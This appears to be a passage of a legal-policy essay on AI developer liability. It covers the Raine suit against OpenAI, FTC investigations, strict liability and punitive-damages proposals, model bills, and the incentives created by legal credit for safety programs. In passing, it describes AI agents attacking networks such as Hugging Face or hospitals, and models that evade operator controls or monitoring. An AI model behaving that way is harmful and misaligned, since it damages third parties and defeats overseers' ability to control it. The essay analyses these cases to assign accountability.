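The suit over Adam Raine's death best shows how safety documents work in court. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August for negligence and strict product liability, among other claims. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) draws heavily on OpenAI's own writing.

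The Raines first accuse OpenAI of disregarding its own safety framework. They allege the company moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google event by a day, and cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. They also say the framework called for extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems, and that employees were dismayed to see it become an afterthought.

If the Raines can prove this, it would be strong evidence of haste. It would be weaker evidence about what caused Adam's death, because OpenAI wrote that framework for catastrophic risks. His parents would still have to show that the skipped work would probably have revealed the problem with conversations about suicide.

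They make the opposite complaint about the Model Spec, which contains OpenAI's instructions for how its models should behave. They object that ChatGPT roughly followed those instructions. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told the model to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. In the May 2024 version, it told the model to give distressed users space to feel heard, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In the same passage, it also told the model to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources. A jury could read the passage as a considered attempt to help people in distress or as a decision to keep them talking.

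The most damaging records may be the ones that OpenAI published later. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, GPT-4o had scored 100% on a self-harm safety test that used single prompts. When OpenAI released its next model in August 2025, it reported that GPT-4o scored only 73.5% on tests with several rounds of conversation. The Raines argue that the company's earlier testing did not reflect how people use the model. The hospitals would make the same argument about a one-hour test of a model that works for days.

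On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines treat the post as an admission that the company already knew this. But OpenAI wrote only that it had learned this "over time", and the Raines allow that it may have found out after the launch. Although the post is good evidence of what OpenAI knew in August, the Raines need to prove what it knew, or should have known, by April.

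According to The Decoder, OpenAI responded that Adam had violated the terms of use and deliberately worked around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Both sides are therefore relying on the same logs, and the jury would have to decide whether those referrals show that the safeguard worked or that OpenAI should have noticed the boy was in danger.

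No jury has yet weighed OpenAI's safety program as evidence in the wrongful death suits against the company. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 such suits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

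### A warning on file

Negligence depends partly on whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger, and a written warning can be almost enough to prove that. Plaintiffs in seven suits filed in November 2025 claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

Two lawsuits over shootings show how much a warning can matter. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old opened fire at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence but did not alert the police, though some of its safety staff had urged it to (Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026)). Victims and their families allege that the company's investigators had found a credible threat and that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane,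 overruled their recommendation. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) also reports OpenAI's response that it did not learn of the shooter's second account until after the attack.

OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the other suit, which concerns the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument is much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had reviewed the conversations.

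OpenAI's reviewers thus created evidence against their employer, and thorough testing can do the same to a developer. Ignorance is a less reliable defense under negligence law because a jury can consider what a company should have known as well as what it did know, and can blame a developer for failing to look. But that failure is harder to prove than knowledge recorded in a memo.

### When a safety claim is itself the offense

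A developer can also be sued for overstating the safety its program provides. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it had made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states base this claim partly on the company's own commitments, such as an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

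The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is looking at similar questions. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported its investigation on September 30. Two weeks later, the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An unnamed source told Curi that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). By the end of October, the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. The FTC has not announced charges against either company.

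The FTC asked for marketing materials together with incident records, which suggests that it wants to compare what the companies told customers with what happened. A claim is deceptive under federal law if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie. For more than two decades, it has brought such cases against companies that promised better data security than they had.

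A finding of deception would help the hospitals only indirectly, because they never bought the product or relied on the developer's claims about it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It typically obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. But if investigators found that the developer had advertised tests it never ran, the hospitals could use the records behind that finding to show carelessness.

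Plaintiffs can cite even a developer's frank public warnings against it. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in California, seeking a court order rather than damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The groups argue that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems.

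Such statements shouldn't carry much weight in a damages case. A general belief that AI is dangerous is weak evidence that a company knew a particular model would break into networks when left alone for hours. The engineer's memo about that model would be far better evidence.

### Would a jury judge the developer fairly?

Jurors would learn of the attack before they heard about the tests, and people who know an outcome tend to think they could have predicted it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some participants whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify them. Others read similar evidence after being told that a flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. A procedure meant to reduce the bias made no significant difference.

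This is a serious objection. Participants in the study who knew about the flood also had the evidence from before it. This weakens the reply, common among advocates of the evidence-only approach, that good records made before an accident will keep jurors fair. Records may help more when they show that outside experts reviewed the same facts in advance and agreed with the developer.

A safe harbor wouldn't remove hindsight bias, though. Under SB 3444, a jury that knew about a $2 billion attack might still have to decide whether the developer had been reckless, and hindsight can distort that judgment too. A protective rule mainly changes who suffers from mistakes. A biased jury may make a careful developer pay under ordinary negligence law, while an immunity may let a careless developer pay nothing even if the jury sees the facts clearly. Juries also judge hospitals, carmakers and everyone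 else too harshly in hindsight, so AI developers would need to explain why they deserve special relief.

Courts can be too impressed by formal procedures. A jury might see a thick binder of test results and conclude that a developer was careful, even if its tests were badly designed.

### Too few cases to know what care means

Developers can fairly complain that nobody can tell them what reasonable care requires for a frontier model. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether developers have any duty to stop their models from contributing to harm, or whether users share the blame for what they tell a model to do.

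The rulings so far have mostly decided whether a case may continue. In a suit over a teenager's death against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, a federal judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Character.AI had been careful. In a case over a murder-suicide, the ruling was about which court should hear the dispute, and a federal judge refused to put the claims aside in favor of a similar suit in state court (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

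More settlements would keep the law unclear for years, but an immunity would make that problem worse. Courts develop a standard of care by deciding negligence cases, and an immunity stops many of those cases before a court decides what care was required. The judges in *The T.J. Hooper* also had no settled rule about radios on tugs, and they considered what a radio cost, what it could have prevented and who was already using one.

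Courts could ask the same about longer tests, and published frameworks should make that easier because they show what each developer promised. But the comparison will be rough because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A jury may have to choose between two experts, neither of whom can cite much established practice.

### Would companies write less down?

The hardest objection to the evidence-only position is that it could discourage frank communication inside companies. The engineer in the hospital example writes a memo because managers pay attention to a written record. If the company's lawyers respond by telling staff to raise such concerns only by phone, the next warning may never reach the person who could delay the release.

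For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed dozens of lawyers, insurers and investigators who respond to data breaches, and found that lawyers often took charge of the investigation to keep its findings out of court. Some lawyers told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all. That can leave a company's own security staff without a clear account of what went wrong. The study doesn't cover AI developers, but they have much the same incentive to keep findings out of court.

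The law already offers some protection against disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers an employee's request for legal advice, and a related rule covers documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither covers ordinary safety work. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

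Another rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 407, bars plaintiffs from using improvements made after an accident to prove negligence or a product defect, although courts may admit them for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. The Raines bring both kinds of claim in a California court, so the changes OpenAI made after Adam's death could be admissible to prove strict liability but not negligence.

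| Record in the hospital example | Can the hospitals use it to prove their case? |
|---|---|
| The engineer's memo to managers before release | Yes |
| The engineer's request for advice from the company's lawyers | Usually not, but they can question the engineer about the same facts |
| A report on how the attack happened | Often, unless the developer had it written because of expected lawsuits |
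| Longer tests that the developer adopted after the attack | Not to prove negligence or a defect in federal court; possibly for strict liability in California |

The memo that could have prevented the attack thus gets the least protection. Supporters of the evidence-only position have two partial answers. First, silence is risky for the company too, since engineers can testify about what they said aloud, and a jury may hold it against a company that it tested a powerful model and kept few notes. Second, developers can't stop writing altogether, because state laws require frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois will require audits. They can still write in vague terms, however.

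A legislature could protect candor more directly by limiting how plaintiffs use certain documents. Federal law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, so that investigators can look for causes without deciding who should pay. Lawyers can still gather the underlying facts themselves. A similar rule could keep an engineer's formal safety warning out of evidence if the developer had promptly investigated it, while leaving the test logs available. The hospitals would lose a useful document, and some careless developers would escape liability as a result. But the hospitals could still try to prove their full $2 billion loss with other evidence.

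## The case for full liability whatever the developer's program

The engineer's memo matters so much to the hospitals because under negligence law they must prove that the developer was careless. Some people would drop that requirement for advanced AI. The developer would then pay for the harm its model caused, whether its testing was excellent, mediocre or fabricated. The hospitals would have to prove only that the model caused their loss and how large the loss was.

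Full liability would make the most difference when the developer had done nothing wrong. If the developer ran every promised test using the best methods available, and the model attacked anyway, the hospitals would probably recover nothing from the developer under negligence law. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties.

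### Why a careful company might still have to pay

In November 1905, a violent storm reached Duluth, Minnesota, while a steamship was tied up at a dock. Leaving would have been dangerous, so the crew stayed and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves drove the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

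Supporters of full liability see the release of a frontier model in much the same way. The developer decides whether and when to release the model, and it earns the revenue. It also knows far more than the hospitals about what the model can do. The hospitals had no say in the release and no chance to test the model or charge for the risk.

The comparison is imperfect because the crew chose to keep the ship at the dock while the storm was battering it, whereas an AI developer imposes only a small chance of harm. Drivers impose small risks on strangers every day and don't have to pay for accidents if they were careful. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher offered a way to distinguish drivers from the developer. Drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another, so each can fairly bear some accidental losses. Someone who imposes a much larger risk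 than they face in return should pay for the resulting harm. On this view, the developer should pay for harm to the hospitals, because they pose no comparable danger to it.

Employment law offers an argument for making the developer pay, but at least as strong an argument for making the customer pay. A delivery firm pays for its driver's careless crash even if it trained the driver well, so perhaps an AI developer should pay for its model's attack even if it tested the model well. But the model was working for the customer, who gave it the task and left it unsupervised, so the customer also resembles the delivery firm.

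Under full liability, a developer would still benefit from a safety program that prevents harm, because it would pay less in damages. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a stick and immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure as a carrot, but full liability already rewards developers for reducing risk. A safeguard that cuts the chance of a $2 billion attack from 2% to 1% saves the developer $20 million on average, while a program that exists only on paper saves it nothing. Judges, juries and verifiers don't have to work out whether the program was effective.

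Full liability would also reduce the legal risk that the engineer's memo creates for the developer. If the developer owes $2 billion in compensatory damages whatever it knew, the memo can't increase that amount. It could still expose the developer to punitive damages, which one prominent proposal would make much larger.

### Weil's two changes to the law

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible", set out his argument in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He wants courts or legislators to apply strict liability to certain harms from advanced AI, and to allow punitive damages that reflect the risk of catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

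His case for strict liability rests partly on the decisions that negligence cases rarely examine. A plaintiff normally has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, such as a longer test. Courts are much less likely to ask whether the developer should have delayed the model for a year of safety research, or not built it at all. Those may be the most important decisions if nobody yet knows how to make such a model reliably safe. Strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to consider them without requiring a court to judge them.

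US courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and if it is not in common use. The second condition could be a problem for Weil. Few companies train frontier models, but few companies transmit electricity either, and the Restatement's commentary treats transmission as common because the wires run everywhere.

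Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Full liability would therefore probably need a statute. Calo also thinks negligence law can push companies toward stronger testing, as it has in computer security.

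### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Strict liability alone doesn't cover harms that nobody could pay for. Suppose that releasing a model creates two risks:

- a 1 in 100 chance of a $2 billion attack, for which the developer could pay;
- a 1 in 1 million chance of a catastrophe costing $20 trillion, after which the developer would be bankrupt and the courts might not be working.

The smaller attack and the catastrophe each have an expected cost of $20 million. Strict liability makes the developer take the smaller attack into account, but the developer can largely ignore the catastrophe because it will never pay most of the damages. Weil would have courts charge for the risk of catastrophe when the smaller attack happens. If they added $2 billion in punitive damages each time, the developer would face another $20 million in expected cost, giving it a reason to care about the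 catastrophe too.

He would reserve the largest awards for harms that resemble the catastrophe, because the same precautions would tend to prevent both. A small theft might justify a large award if the model secretly evaded its operator's controls to commit it, while an expensive crash might justify none if the model had only misread a road sign.

This would change the purpose of punitive damages, which currently punish malice or recklessness. Weil would allow them against a developer that was neither malicious nor reckless. His proposal conflicts with Connecticut's cybersecurity law, which protects companies with good programs from punitive damages but not from compensatory damages. That approach has little downside for ordinary data breaches, but for AI it could remove the only damages meant to reflect uncompensable harm. On Weil's view, a safety program should reduce punitive damages only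 to the extent that it reduces the risk.

Two Supreme Court rulings are a serious obstacle to punitive damages of this kind. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were 1 in 100,000, the award would have to be $20 billion, ten times the hospitals' loss. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone a catastrophe would hurt is outside it. A legislature might avoid some of these limits by making the extra sum a penalty paid to the state. The public might also object less to that than to the hospitals collecting several times their loss.

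Courts would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ enormously. In the example, an estimate ten times too high makes the award ten times too large. This part of Weil's proposal is much weaker than strict liability, which spares the court a difficult judgment.

Weil, now at the University of Houston, still thinks the law has a gap. He warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). For example, the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct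 and for catastrophic risks.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills in July 2026 for state legislators to adapt. One, described in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), imposes strict liability for catastrophes. The other, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, extends product liability to frontier models.

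| | Strict liability bill | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths, more than 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Any harm that the state's product liability law covers |
| What the victim must prove | The model caused the harm | The model was defective and caused the harm |
| Who can be liable | Frontier developers | Developers, distributors and deployers |
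| Role of the safety program | None in deciding whether the developer owes compensation | Evidence of whether the model was defective |

The strict liability bill covers nearly the same harms as SB 3444, the Illinois immunity bill, but has the opposite legal effect. If the harm came to $2 billion, the hospitals would recover in full even from a perfectly careful developer. The bill also lets victims add up harm over any 12-month period, so forty separate $25 million attacks could count as one catastrophe. The developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own.

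The Future of Life Institute's better reason for strict liability is that victims can't see the evidence. It argues that proving negligence or a defect is an impossible burden when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. "Impossible" is too strong, since the families suing OpenAI have found plenty to cite, but many of them had chat logs, and the hospitals would start with much less evidence. The institute also argues that the most powerful AI companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care. That is a weak reason for strict liability, because a company that fails to take reasonable care is already liable for negligence.

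The product liability bill is milder than its name suggests, because a court would have to consider whether the developer had reasonable safety protocols and whether its testing was reasonable in scope, rigor and independence. Following a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability". The bill therefore takes the evidence-only position, with a longer list of evidence. The list resembles the four factors in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, except that victims could rely on this one in their own lawsuits.

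Some items on the list would help the hospitals a great deal. The court would consider whether the developer had tested its control mechanisms under realistic conditions and whether a person could have intervened in time. A one-hour test would look inadequate for a product that works unattended for days.

The Future of Life Institute also addresses the risk that companies will write less down. Its proposal would require developers to keep test results, incident reports and other safety records for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could infer that they would have hurt its case. The records would have to cover any decision to release a model despite known risks, so a developer that discussed the engineer's warning only by phone might be worse off than one with a memo on file.

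### The CLAIM Act and bills like it

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A safety program could therefore make a harmful incident less likely, but proving that the program was careful would not be enough to defeat a claim.

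A competing Senate bill would give the developer's program a much larger role. The bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the liability could be criminal as well as civil. The developer's tests and safeguards would be its main evidence that the limits were reasonable.

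New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, in committee since October, would impose strict liability for chatbots. Providers would be responsible for injuries to users even if they had exercised all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. The bill would help a family like the Raines more than the hospitals, because it creates a duty to prevent injury "to a user", and the hospitals never used the model.

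### What Bessent opposed and what the companies wanted

On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned the House Financial Services Committee against any liability exemption for AI companies. He argued that the surest way to achieve safety is to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to Wright (2026), in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*.

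He was more specific on television the following week. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world, "but we want the government to give us a liability shield". That misstates what the companies had asked for that month. Three days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. In it, he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" because of antitrust law.

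An antitrust waiver lets competitors talk to each other without breaking the rules against collusion, but it would not reduce what Anthropic owed the hospitals. The 10% figure also seems to come from one Anthropic researcher, who gave it as an upper limit, not from a joint statement by the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed Amodei's essay, but its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI didn't currently think a waiver was necessary.

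It is reasonable to object to the waiver on the grounds that companies setting safety standards together might agree on low ones, and could later cite them in court as industry practice. But Bessent's description fits OpenAI's support for SB 3444 in April far better than it fits Amodei's essay, and OpenAI had withdrawn its support for the bill's liability protection by the end of May.

Bessent did not clearly endorse full liability either. Eastland reported that Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules, and under existing law a careful developer will often owe nothing. His testimony is evidence of opposition to special protection, but supporters of the evidence-only position also oppose it.

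### When the loss is larger than the company

A developer can't pay more than it has, and a catastrophe could wipe out much of even the largest developer's value just when victims needed it. Limited assets also weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Full liability may therefore be least effective for the largest harms.

Weil proposes two ways to address the risk that a developer couldn't pay for the harm it causes. Punitive damages would charge the developer for the largest risks while it can still pay. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, as most drivers already must under state law, in amounts that reflect the harm their models could plausibly do. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill has no insurance requirement, and the institute's summary of its strict liability bill doesn't mention one. Without insurance, victims could go uncompensated if the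 developer goes bankrupt.

Insurance could reward safety programs without reducing developers' liability. An insurer could charge less to a developer whose safeguards seemed to work, and the hospitals would still collect in full. Unlike a verifier with legal immunity, the insurer would have a reason to look closely, because it would lose its own money if it mistook a program that existed only on paper for a real one.

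All this depends on whether insurers will sell the policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Anthropic's warning to investors raises the same doubt about coverage for catastrophes. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are no past AI catastrophes. They may also face many claims at once if one flaw affects every copy of a model.

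Supporters of compulsory insurance can answer that if no insurer will cover a model, third parties such as hospitals shouldn't have to bear its risks. This is persuasive if insurers refuse because they have examined the model and found it dangerous, but less so if they refuse because they have no data, since that would also keep a fairly safe new model off the market.

US nuclear law offers a compromise by capping liability and making insurance pools compulsory. After a serious accident, the pools would provide roughly $16 billion, mostly from payments that reactor operators must make afterward. Operators spread the cost across more than 90 reactors, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an AI pool would be smaller or would charge each member much more.

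### Would full liability keep useful models off the market?

A developer that pays for all of a model's harm but receives only some of its benefits may be too cautious. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, give the public $10 billion in other benefits and cause $2 billion in expected harm. Releasing it would leave society $9 billion better off, but a fully liable developer would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model.

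This is the best economic objection to full liability, and it applies most strongly to uses such as medical research, which benefit many people besides paying customers. Supporters of full liability can reply that the government could subsidize those benefits directly. Excusing the developer from damages is also a subsidy, but the money comes from whichever hospitals the model attacks.

A legislature could handle the conflict as Congress did with childhood vaccines. After lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s, Congress limited those lawsuits in 1986 and created a program that compensates people for certain injuries without proof of fault. A tax on each dose funds the program. A similar fund for AI would address much of the fairness argument even if developers were not fully liable, though it would need far more money to cover a $2 billion attack.

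A more general objection is that courts are the wrong institution to manage AI risks. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to do so consistently or fairly. This objection is stronger against negligence than against strict liability, because a court applying strict liability has fewer technical questions to answer. It still has to decide which model caused the harm and whether someone else should share liability.

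### Users who misuse a model, and models nobody can recall

The customer who left the agent unattended seems at least partly to blame for the attack. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* objects to a Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when users break securities law, calling the idea "bad economics and bad law". The bill excuses providers that take reasonable preventive steps, so the objection would apply more strongly to strict liability.

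The usual reply is joint and several liability. The hospitals could collect the full $2 billion from any liable company without waiting for the developer and its customer to resolve their dispute, and that company could then sue the others for their shares. The product liability bill works this way, and a court dividing the damages would consider what each company contributed to the harm and what it knew.

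The strict liability bill handles this worse because it exempts deployers and end users, which would give a customer less reason to supervise its agents. The hospitals could probably still sue the customer for negligence, because the bill leaves existing claims in place. Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor who objected to SB 3444, suggested a more sensible division. She told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

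Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint. They publish the model's weights for anyone to download, so they can't monitor how people use the model, restore safeguards that someone has removed, or withdraw it when a danger appears. The strict liability bill would nonetheless make them liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model for five years after release. Under the product liability bill, a developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. That exception doesn't cover changes the developer should have known its release would make possible, which probably include removing safeguards.

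Supporters reply that a developer that can't recall a model should be more careful before releasing it. They add that the developer, not the hospitals, chose to give up control. This is a fair answer for a model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. But open weights also let outside researchers study a model and small companies build on it, and a developer that charges nothing for the model has no revenue from it to pay for insurance. If American developers stopped publishing weights, users could still download models from foreign companies with no assets in the United States, and the hospitals could collect very little from a court judgment against one of those companies.

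## Whether legal credit makes a company more careful

Full liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but it can also discourage the company from looking for harm it has already done. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) shows how this happens with corporate crime. Monitoring employees deters some of them from breaking the law, but it also uncovers crimes the government would have missed, and under strict liability the company pays a penalty for each one.

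Suppose a company's employees commit ten frauds a year. Each does $1.2 million of harm, and the government discovers one in ten. If the fine is $12 million per discovered fraud, the company pays an average of $12 million a year, which equals the harm. The company then sets up a monitoring system that prevents half the frauds and reveals 60% of the rest to the government. The harm falls to $6 million a year, but the government now discovers three frauds and collects $36 million, which is $24 million more than the company would have paid without monitoring.

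A higher fine makes the problem worse. If the government doubled it, the company would pay $24 million a year without monitoring and $72 million with it. Monitoring saves the company money only if it prevents enough crime to offset the fines for the crimes it exposes. If it prevented nine frauds in ten, the company would expect to pay $7.2 million and would have good reason to set it up.

This matters more for incidents that only the developer can see than for disasters like the attack on the hospitals, because a loss that large attracts investigators whatever the developer does. If a model evades its monitoring during an internal test, only the developer could have logs of the incident, and without them it has nothing to report.

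### A high penalty with a discount

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, looked for a rule that would make companies both prevent misconduct and uncover it. Strict liability already encourages preventive measures, such as financial controls, which make misconduct harder without changing the chance that the government finds out. But it can discourage monitoring, investigating and reporting, because these raise that chance. It also makes a company's threats to report its staff less believable, because employees may doubt that the company will turn them in if it would be fined as a result.

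Their solution is a high penalty with a reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Even a company that does everything right pays a large amount, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. In the fraud example, the company with the monitoring system would pay $1.2 million divided by 0.6, or $2 million, for each discovered fraud. Three discoveries would cost it $6 million, equal to the harm its employees still do. A company that didn't monitor would keep paying $12 million a year.

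The remaining payment affects how much risky business a company does. Suppose a model would earn its developer $30 million, a good safety program would cost $20 million, and the model would cause $20 million of expected harm even with the program. Releasing it would leave society $10 million worse off. A developer with immunity would release it anyway and make $10 million, while one that had to pay for the harm would not.

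Arlen and Kraakman therefore support credit, but not the kind that lets a careful company pay nothing. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had already given companies some legal privilege for their environmental audits, and some states granted immunity for violations that a company found, disclosed and corrected. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that neither the audit privileges nor the federal sentencing guidelines gave companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

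Their analysis only partly fits AI. They wrote mainly about employees who break the law on purpose, though they expected the basic structure to work for accidents where strict liability applies. They left out private lawsuits, which raise further problems, so their argument doesn't directly justify reducing the hospitals' damages. Monitoring deters employees partly because they fear dismissal or prison. An AI model faces neither, so monitoring it helps only if the developer acts on what it finds.

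### A real program against a paper one

Any discount for good programs requires somebody to recognize them. A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that. A developer has a 5% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. It can choose one of two programs:

- a real program, which costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance to 2%;
- a paper program, which costs $1 million a year and changes nothing.

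Assume for now that the developer can afford any judgment and that victims always identify it as the cause. Under full liability, it pays for all the harm it causes. Under the alternative, it pays 60% less if it has any documented program.

| Choice | Yearly cost under full liability | Yearly cost with 60% off for any documented program |
|---|---|---|
| No program | $50 million | $50 million |
| Paper program | $1 million + $50 million = $51 million | $1 million + $20 million = $21 million |
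| Real program | $20 million + $20 million = $40 million | $20 million + $8 million = $28 million |

The real program is the cheapest option under full liability, but the credit makes the paper program cheapest. The credit reduces expected payments by $12 million for a developer with a real program and by $30 million for one with a paper program, because the second developer causes more harm and so has more liability to reduce.

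If the credit reduces compensation, victims' expected losses rise from $20 million to $50 million a year because the developer has switched to the paper program. Victims also go from being fully compensated to bearing $30 million of those losses themselves.

### How accurate the test must be

A legislature would try to limit the credit to real programs, but any test will misclassify some programs. Suppose real programs pass with probability r and paper programs with probability q. The discount is then worth 60% × r × $20 million to a developer with a real program, and 60% × q × $50 million to one with a paper program.

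The credit strengthens the incentive to choose the real program only if it is worth more to the developer that has one:

r × $20 million > q × $50 million

Dividing both sides by r and by $50 million gives:

q / r < 20 / 50 = 0.4

In general, q/r must be lower than the expected harm with the real program divided by the expected harm without it. If the test passes 90% of real programs, it must pass fewer than 36% of paper ones. This condition doesn't depend on the 60% discount, so changing the discount can't make up for a test that is too inaccurate. It only changes how much good or damage the credit does.

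A test that misses this target weakens the incentive, but the paper program becomes cheaper than the real one only if the test misses by a lot. If 90% of real programs pass, as in the table, the real program costs $29.2 million in total.

| Share of paper programs that pass | Cost of the paper program | How much cheaper the real program is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $48.0 million | $18.8 million |
| 36% | $40.2 million | $11.0 million, the same as under full liability |
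| 60% | $33.0 million | $3.8 million |
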